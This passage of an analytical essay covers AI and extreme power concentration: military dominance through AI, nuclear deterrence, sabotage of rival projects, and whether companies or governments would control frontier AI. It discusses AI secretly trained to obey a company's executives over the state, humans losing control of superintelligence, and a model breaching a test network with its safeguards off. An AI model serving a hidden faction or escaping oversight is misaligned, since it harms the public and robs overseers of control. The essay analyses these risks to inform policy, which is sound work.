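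The law offers limited protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space but has no means of enforcement, and a 2015 American law lets citizens own the materials they extract there. Other countries' main protection would be time, because they could see a project on this scale coming years in advance, while they still had armies, and in some cases nuclear weapons, to oppose it.

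## Turning a lead in AI into military dominance

A country with a large lead in AI could use its AI to build weapons that no other state could resist, without waiting for its economy to outgrow everyone else's.

Superintelligence is AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for it to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. First, military power must rise in a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. Second, the new weapons must overcome existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. In practice, the leader has to turn software into weapons that its forces can use, and its AI project has to survive any attack meant to stop it.

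A state could become very powerful without meeting all of these conditions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "subnuclear dominance" to mean the power to subdue opponents while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example by wrecking a country's infrastructure with a cyber attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat nuclear forces too, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many of the others have no nuclear-armed ally. Subnuclear dominance might be enough to control those countries, but not the whole world.

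### From software to weapons

A cyber weapon needs no factory, so a lead in AI would probably affect cyber attack first. The British government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can carry out such attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately plant a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but its GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

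The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter less here than they would for ordinary crime, because a government with its own AI could switch them off too. The lack of defenders matters more, because an armed force watches its important networks and can use AI to find flaws before an enemy does. Breaking into one company is also much easier than disabling a country's armed forces all at once. Still, the result worried Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

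Physical weapons take longer. The United States chose a company to build the F-35 fighter in 2001 and first declared the aircraft ready for combat in 2015. Small drones are much quicker to produce, and Ukraine made more than a million in 2024.

The American armed forces are only now reorganising around autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). It would put scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for starting operations, along with deadlines for guidance on robotics careers and for nominating a commander (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new combatant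 command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act.

A lead in AI becomes a military lead only after the armed forces have bought weapons that use it, trained people to work with them and changed how they fight. The United States, for example, has some of the world's best AI models but is still working out who should command its drones.

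International law is unlikely to slow this process soon. In November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules on weapons that can choose and attack targets with little human oversight. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a convention with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. The members agreed to work on possible rules until 2028 but did not settle whether those rules would be binding. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed forces have used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, but not yet on a large scale.

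### How long would the advantage last?

Better AI could shorten weapons development, but it would do the same for a rival slightly behind. Suppose AI cuts the time to design and build a new weapon from five years to six months, and a rival gets equally good AI three months after the leader. If the two have similar industries, the leader has the weapon at month six and the rival has it at month nine. The leader has only those three months to use its advantage or stop the rival from catching up.

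Katzke and Futerman add that other states would see a gradual improvement coming and could interfere with it. An intelligence explosion might leave them less time, but factories would limit how quickly the leader's new weapons reached the battlefield.

States have had temporary military advantages before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union, which later built quieter submarines. The Pentagon has named the project to create its new drone command after Agincourt, where English archers defeated a larger French army in 1415, but Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

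### Would rivals sabotage the project?

A country that saw a rival approaching a strategic monopoly would have good reason to act before the rival achieved it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the prospect of such action already deters governments from seeking a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

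Under MAIM, a state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as interfering with the training of a rival's model. If that failed, it could move on to open cyber attacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that the leading state could protect itself by building underground. This would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage.

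The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but it would have to sabotage a rival's AI programme before the rival gained a monopoly, based on a guess about its progress. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a country with a large lead has already trained its most important systems. He also expects that strikes on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would therefore have to risk war while the danger was still uncertain.

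Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size would be hard to hide, because other countries could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers. This is convincing if progress requires enormous new data centres, but a software intelligence explosion would involve no new construction for satellites to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to reduce the uncertainty, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a site was building a dangerous model without revealing its secrets, but the leader would have to agree to the inspections.

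A large lead could also make sabotage short of a military attack less effective. If the leader's AI was much better at finding and fixing security flaws, a rival's hackers might fail, leaving the rival to choose between bombing the data centres and accepting defeat.

Past cases give some reason to doubt that governments would bomb data centres. Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Bombing American or Chinese data centres would be far more dangerous than the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran, because either country could respond with nuclear weapons.

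Fear of sabotage might still persuade a government to slow down or accept inspections. But it would protect smaller countries only indirectly, because few of them could carry out the sabotage themselves.

### Does a race defeat itself?

In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China did. People who favour such a race often argue that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that if this is true, the race is too dangerous to start.

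One argument against the United States racing China to superintelligence starts with spying. If China can steal the results of an American project, it will keep pace and the United States will gain little. If it can't, it has a stronger reason to attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid both problems if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not need to race. It could try to hide its progress, but that would probably fail. China might also hold off because it expected to win the race, but in a race that close neither side would have time to spare for safety.

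Achieving military dominance through AI would bring further dangers. An AI system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be exceptionally dangerous if people lost control of it, and the sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave researchers little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could threaten their own country's democracy.

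Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Its expected score is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is better if p is greater than 1/9, so the government would need only a little trust in its rival to choose it.

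This conclusion depends on the low score for winning alone. If a government valued that outcome at 12 instead of 2, it would do better to race no matter what its rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would be better off holding back. A president who was confident that the AI would obey and that China would not attack could easily value victory that highly.

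Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which fear leads a government to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent would reverse the decision. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing, and the difficulty of checking also makes sabotage unreliable.

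### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot make Russia give up anything Russia considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, made this comparison in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained that Russia can resist because it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

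AI could help an attacker destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down missiles in flight, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that it would help enough to prevent retaliation.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is full of noise, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, and underwater drones might follow a submarine once they had found it. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and the defender could use decoys, jam the sensors or keep its submarines in protected waters near home. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

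The attacker would also have to destroy every submarine at about the same time. A single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. Even with a 99 percent chance against each submarine, the attack would fail about one time in ten.

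Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can examine. It could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to strike. However, the defender has some cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster.

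Missile defence has to work in less than half an hour against objects that travel at 20 times the speed of sound, many of which may be decoys. Winter-Levy mentions American plans for a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If 100 warheads survived a first strike and the defence stopped 95 percent of them, five would still land. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would risk losing even one major city in a war with China.

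Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most uncertain of the possibilities. Nuclear powers use separate networks, different software and some non-digital equipment, and they bury some command posts 700 metres underground. An attacker could not test its plan on the real networks, since an attempt might look like the start of a war. Retaliation may not require a working government. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its forces could retaliate if its leaders were dead.

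AI could help defenders too. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists the survival and resilience of nuclear forces among the areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk. But most of these arguments assume that the defender has time to respond. Lalwani acknowledges that a very rapid AI takeoff could change the outcome, and nobody can rule out an unforeseen method of detection.

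### Could cheap AI labour change the outcome?

Pimpale thinks nuclear forces have been safe so far because destroying them would be too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. An attacker has to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy missile silos, prevent a launch while its own weapons are on their way, and stop any weapons that survive. It also has to overcome its own leaders' reluctance to kill millions of people. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which could make dense networks of radar satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in space affordable. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that an attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

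His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI reduces the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender.

Pimpale's own figures make such a large reduction look difficult. He examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on sales and administration, and 31 to 51 percent on production. If AI did all the research and development, sales and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A $10 million interceptor would still cost at least $3.1 million. To make it ten times cheaper, AI would also have to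 cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

Some savings on production might be possible, since production costs include engineers' salaries and the price of many components mostly reflects research and testing. Pimpale also expects larger savings on military equipment, which involves more paperwork and staff with security clearances. But his claim that the forecast doesn't need progress in robotics seems doubtful when production costs are this high. A leader with a much larger economy could overcome this problem by outspending its rival three to one.

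The more serious difficulty is that the rival's costs must stay high for years. If China, whose models are only months behind, also used AI to make missiles ten times cheaper, its missiles would cost $100,000 and American interceptors $1 million, so the cost ratio would be the same as before. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a lead long enough to build several huge projects while other countries watch the satellites go up, and a few months would hardly be enough.

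To dominate the world, a state would also have to disarm more than one rival. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage. If the United States disarmed only China, Russia would have strong reason to disperse its weapons and prepare to launch them.

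### The danger of believing that it might work

The country leading in AI could benefit from its ability to attack without using it. Pimpale argues that a country that could credibly threaten to win almost any war would have enormous influence in negotiations. But the threat works only if the other side believes it. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could test the whole attack plan in advance, and a mistake could kill millions of people.

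Weaker states might react to the possibility of such an attack long before anyone could carry it out. The research organisation RAND concluded from a series of expert workshops that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could make a crisis more dangerous, according to Government Executive (2018). A government that feared losing its weapons might build more of them, prepare to launch them at the first warning, or strike first.

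Launching on warning increases the risk of an accidental war. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the report was a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, warns that an officer who relied too heavily on AI might not question such a report. It argues that states more confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Efforts to make a rival's weapons vulnerable could therefore endanger the leader in AI as well.

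The United States and China have agreed on at least one safeguard. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in a decision to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). This would not stop either country from using AI to look for the other's submarines.

### Do cheap autonomous weapons help weaker states?

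A country far behind in frontier AI could still have useful military AI, such as drones that find their own targets. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 chip. It also describes a data set of Chinese origin for training AI to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Restrictions on the most powerful chips do little to stop weapons that run on much weaker hardware.

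In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed strategic bombers at their airfields. One analyst quoted in Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* said a $500 drone had destroyed a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. Russia had long warned that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its strategic forces, but the threat did not stop Ukraine. The attack shows that a weaker country can use drones to destroy part of a nuclear power's arsenal, though bombers parked in the open are much easier targets than submarines at sea.

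RAND's recent work also suggests that AI will not simply reward the country with the best technology. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the American military use AI in ways that take advantage of large numbers, deception, resilience to cyber attack and mission command, which leaves local commanders to decide how to carry out their orders. Weaker states can use most of these too. For example, they can deceive an enemy with dummy launchers, and scattered units that make their own decisions are harder to disable with one attack on their headquarters.

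However, cheap weapons favour a weaker state only while the stronger one fights with expensive ones. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while a drone it might shoot down costs tens of thousands of dollars. The Pentagon's new command is supposed to fix this by "winning the cost exchange" with its own mass-produced drones. If both sides have cheap weapons, the side that can make more of them has the advantage. That may be the country with the most factories, currently China, even if American companies have better AI.

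Cheap drones are also better for resisting an invasion than for imposing terms on an enemy. They have helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army, but have not forced Russia to withdraw. A country that wanted to rule others would have to occupy them or coerce them in some other way, and thousands of hidden drones could inflict heavy losses on an occupying army. The drones would offer less protection against a leader in AI that could shut down a country's power grid from abroad and keep it off until the country obeyed.

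## Whether a company or a government would end up in control

In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI and the government commands the armed forces. If the country gained a decisive lead, that would not settle who controlled the AI systems behind it. A president might take over the leading company, its executives might gain power over the president, or the president and the executives might rule together.

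At present the government is far stronger than a frontier AI company. The company needs building permits, grid connections and imported chips, and officials can refuse or delay all of them. They can also cancel its contracts, prosecute its executives and send armed marshals to its data centres. The company's staff understand its models better than anyone in government does, but this expertise gives the company little protection from a court order unless the government can't manage without the models.

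Britain's East India Company was a private company that became a great military power. It conquered much of India, and by the early 1800s it had more than 200,000 soldiers, but it never came close to ruling Britain. In 1773 it needed a government loan of £1.4 million to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament used the occasion to start regulating it. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the government took over its territory and its army. But a government facing an intelligence explosion might have only months to assert control, rather than the century Parliament had.

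A government's dependence on a company can protect the company better than soldiers would. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them. Musk couldn't easily stop working with the government either. He threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the space station, but backed down within hours.

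### Cotra's case that a company could overpower a state

Cotra starts from the same kind of dependence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find security flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow, and the police may need it against drones that can hunt down anyone.

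As long as several companies sell systems of similar quality, nobody has to rely on just one. But if an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead, rival systems might be useless against its AI. If that company were Anthropic, for example, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude" for protection from Claude.

A company in that position could sell the police and the army AI trained to put the chief executive's orders first, so that the government would in effect be employing double agents. Or the company could sell nothing, use a vast AI workforce to design weapons, and become a threat to the American armed forces. Cotra thinks either outcome depends on how fast AI improves.

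The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that only comparable AI can stop AI. Officials could shut down a company's AI workforce by cutting the power to its data centres, even if they didn't understand the models running there. But this works only while the government can do without the company's AI. Once that AI also defends the power grid and the military's networks, switching it off would leave the country open to attack by a foreign power. A company could therefore become too important to shut down long before it had any weapons of its own.

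One of the two remedies Cotra proposes is to require companies to sell any model they use internally. This rule would help the government as well as rival companies, but it would not give them the leader's chips, and a company could technically comply by charging a price that hardly anyone could pay. Selling the strongest models to anyone would also give criminals access to them.

The other remedy is to require law-following AI, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training the models to obey the company instead. This deals directly with the double agents. But governments make and interpret the law, so it would protect a state from a company better than citizens from the state. Both remedies need a third party to verify that companies comply. If that were a government agency, its head would gain a good deal of power too.

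A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding in detail what values companies trained into their models and when they could release them. Linch finds this fairly worrying too, because it brings its own risks to safety and the distribution of power. Another reader, Nate Sharpe, asked whether it would be better to avoid building AI that matches human researchers.

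### A 23 percent chance of rule by fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, describes the main routes by which a very small group could take control of humanity's future and estimates the probability of each. Together, the estimates come to about 23 percent for control by fewer than 25 people. China's Politburo, which had 24 members when it took office in 2022, would fall just under that limit.

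The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold should count only 11.5 percentage points towards the overall risk. nonplus based the figures partly on intuition and partly on a simple model that uses more detailed intuitions as inputs, and gives wide ranges around them.

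More than half of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler would already face few checks at home, so the main obstacle would be other countries. That obstacle is large for China today because it is short of computing power.

The other leading route is a partnership between the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company. The politician has legal authority and command of the army, and the company can supply AI workers that don't refuse orders. Obstacles include courts, legislators, rival companies and the partners' distrust of each other. The politician could have the executives arrested once they had delivered the AI, and the executives could secretly make the AI loyal to themselves.

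Company-led routes total only about 8 percent, or roughly a third of the risk. In the version Hadshar described for 80,000 Hours, the executives of one company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world after an intelligence explosion puts their AI far ahead. According to nonplus, the figure is low mainly because the company's own government could notice the threat and would be strong enough to end it.

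Cotra's scenario requires the government to fail to stop the company in time. The government might not notice the danger, because a software intelligence explosion needs no new buildings and a company can keep its best model to itself. Employees could warn an official, but a company that automated its research would have fewer of them. A government might also see the danger and choose not to act. A president who feared falling behind China, or whom the company had helped in an election, might prefer a bargain to a confrontation. The company would then be taking part in the joint route, so a low figure for companies acting alone is only partly reassuring.

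### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest thing so far to a test of power between a company and a government began in July 2025, when Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

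Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, sets out what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defense contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work either.

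Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington because the department had used two separate legal powers. In August a Californian judge found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge held that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI.

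On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of products the government buys. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work that the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

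Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also argues that any American company that refused a Pentagon demand would risk punishment, according to Law360's summary of the petition (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

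The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government issued the removal order just ten days after Hegseth's ultimatum, while the courts had still not finished with the matter more than eight months later. That supports nonplus's view that a government has the means to restrain a company. But although the Pentagon took away a customer, Anthropic kept its models, its computing power and its two prohibitions. The dispute is therefore much stronger evidence that the government can hurt an AI company than that it can make one obey.

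The Pentagon could also do without Claude because OpenAI, whose models were about as good, announced its own agreement with the department within a day of the deadline. If the only alternative supplier had been 180 days behind, the armed forces would have had to accept systems about a third as capable, at the recent pace of capability doubling every 3.6 months. If capability doubled every two weeks, the replacement would have been less than 1/7,000 as capable, and a defense secretary would have found it very hard to carry out the threat.

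Each side feared something that researchers on power concentration also fear. The court accepted that a supplier might secretly shape the behaviour of AI inside the armed forces, which is a milder version of Cotra's double agents. Anthropic feared that a government with obedient AI would use it against its own citizens. The phrase "any lawful use" leaves the department's lawyers to decide what is lawful. American agencies can already buy data about people's movements without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a detailed account of almost anyone's life.

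### How a government could nationalise an AI company

Congress could pass a law to buy a company. The Constitution requires fair compensation, which for a leading AI company would be at least hundreds of billions of dollars. There are precedents. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government returned them in 1920. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of the country's nuclear material and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Private companies could not own reactors until 1954.

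A president who acted alone would have much weaker legal authority. The Supreme Court stopped Truman from keeping the steel mills he had seized, and Congress long ago let the power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapse.

A government can take partial control of a company more easily than full control. In August 2025 the American government acquired about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised into shares. Two months earlier, it had approved a Japanese company's purchase of US Steel in return for a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. Neither deal needed a new law. A golden share in an AI company might let a president veto the release of a model or a change in how the company trained it. Officials can also put pressure on a company through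 contracts, export licences and security clearances.

For these reasons, Linch is probably right about partial nationalisation, but less clearly right about full nationalisation. Partial control may also be harder to check, because a president could gain influence over an AI company through a private agreement, with no congressional committee overseeing it. A law to nationalise the company would have to survive a public debate, and Congress could attach conditions, as it did in 1946 when it created a joint committee of both houses to oversee the nuclear programme.

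In China, a company would have little chance of prevailing against the government. In October 2020 the billionaire Jack Ma criticised the country's financial regulators. Within two weeks, the authorities stopped his company, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history, two days before it was due. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

### Too much state or too little

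Owning a company doesn't guarantee control of what it makes. In 1887 Woodrow Wilson, then a political scientist, distinguished politics, which decides what a government should do, from administration, which carries it out. Ministers could still make all the political decisions while one company's AI handled the administration. They would have to ask the company whether the AI had followed their instructions if they no longer had officials who could tell.

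The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state that overwhelms society and one too weak to enforce its laws. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It makes surveillance and enforcement cheap, which favours an overbearing state. It also lets private firms outperform public services and draw away skilled staff, which could leave the state with formal authority but little capacity to use it.

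A government could have too much power over the public and, at the same time, too little over the company that supplies its technology. For example, it might watch every citizen closely through a system that only the supplier understood. Better surveillance would not correct this, but public employees who could inspect and replace the supplier's models would. Governments therefore have good reason to build their own technical expertise before they automate, even if buying the whole service from one supplier would be cheaper.

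### One project or several?

Several companies now compete to develop the most advanced AI. A government could let them keep competing or merge them into a central project, with or without nationalising them.

The main safety argument for a merger is that it would reduce the pressure to hurry. Suppose two American companies are one month apart and the best Chinese project is seven months behind the leader. If the leader stops for more than a month to fix a safety problem, the other American company overtakes it. If the two merge, they can stop for up to seven months before the Chinese project overtakes them. A single project would also have fewer sites to guard, while a spy facing several companies can choose the one with the worst security.

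The project might not use the extra time for safety. Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its attempt. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered. The Manhattan Project was also well hidden from Americans who might have questioned it, although the Soviet Union had spies inside. Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned what the project was only after President Roosevelt died.

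Competing companies can catch one another's mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. If one company's method of controlling its models is flawed, the others may not share the flaw. Customers and the government can also switch to a competitor. A central project would remove these protections and, as Forethought warns, leave the strongest capabilities with a handful of officials or executives.

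The choice therefore involves two dangers. If, for example, a merger lowered the chance of people losing control of AI from 10 to 6 percent but raised the chance of a small group seizing power from 5 to 12 percent, the combined risk would rise from 15 to 18 percent. With slightly different guesses, it would fall. The 23 percent estimate can't settle whether a merger would reduce the combined risk, because it assumes that people can control their AI and so leaves out the danger that a merger might reduce.

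One reason to keep several projects for now is that separate companies can merge later if the race becomes too dangerous, while breaking up a central project that already ran much of the government would need the consent of the people in charge of it.

Some people in the AI industry prefer a single leader that is not the government. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep what he calls "plan C" as an option. Under this plan, safety-minded companies would advance as fast as they can to gain the largest possible lead, then use that lead to make their AI safe. They would release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Alexander contrasted this plan with the view that worried employees should resign and warn the public.

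Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that plan C is in practice the same as openly trying to dominate. In both cases a group decides that powerful AI is dangerous, that its own members are the good ones, and that they must therefore build it first. Vitalik claims only medium confidence in this. The objection is convincing about power, because a company that carried out plan C successfully would hold the kind of lead Cotra fears, and outsiders would have only its promise to give that lead up. It is less convincing about safety, since a careful leader with six months to spare is still better than a careless one.

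### The proposals of November 2026

An agreed limit on how capable AI may become would prevent anyone from gaining such a lead, at least while the limit held. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, like those Pachocki had suggested. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

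Amodei had similarly called on the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) advises readers to ignore such appeals. The heads of the leading companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023 and then sped up. After agreeing in 2026 that progress should slow, they released several more models that beat their earlier ones.

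That describes their conduct fairly, but it doesn't prove they are insincere. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to rivals, which is why its leaders might want a rule that binds everyone. A better test is whether they accept inspections. The accord that companies signed at the White House in September left the checking to committees of their own boards, as Görgen complained.

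Companies would also need the state's help to agree on limits. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so a pact on limits might be illegal without government approval. The government could attach conditions to its approval, and if it enforced the pact, it would have to know how capable each company's best model was. Limits that the companies proposed could therefore strengthen the government's position.

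The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to take the lead. On 30 November, he called for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and warned that AI could soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

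The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the governments that matter most. But G20 agreements are not legally binding, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Independent checks would change the balance of power between companies and states the most, because a government can restrain a company only if it knows what the company has built. The checks would also have to cover military projects, which governments are least willing to open to inspectors.

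## How far these scenarios rest on speculation

No government has ever run a country without human officials and soldiers, and nobody has ever ruled the world. Critics therefore call these scenarios speculation. They may mean any of four things, each of which needs a different answer: that nothing similar has happened before, that a plotter would need too many things to go right, that the models rest on very little data, or that the probabilities are guesses.

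### No precedent

Most parts of the scenarios have happened somewhere. Officers have staged coups, elected leaders have taken over courts, and a trading company conquered much of India. But a ruler who needs hardly any people has no precedent. In every past coup, some people had to obey, so past coups provide little evidence about a leader whose machines do the work.

The probability of an unprecedented event is hard to estimate, but it isn't necessarily low. Before August 1945, no country had destroyed a city with a single bomb, but physicists had good reason to expect it was possible because they had measured how much energy a splitting uranium atom releases. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how generals, voters and rival states would respond to an automated army.

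### How long is the chain?

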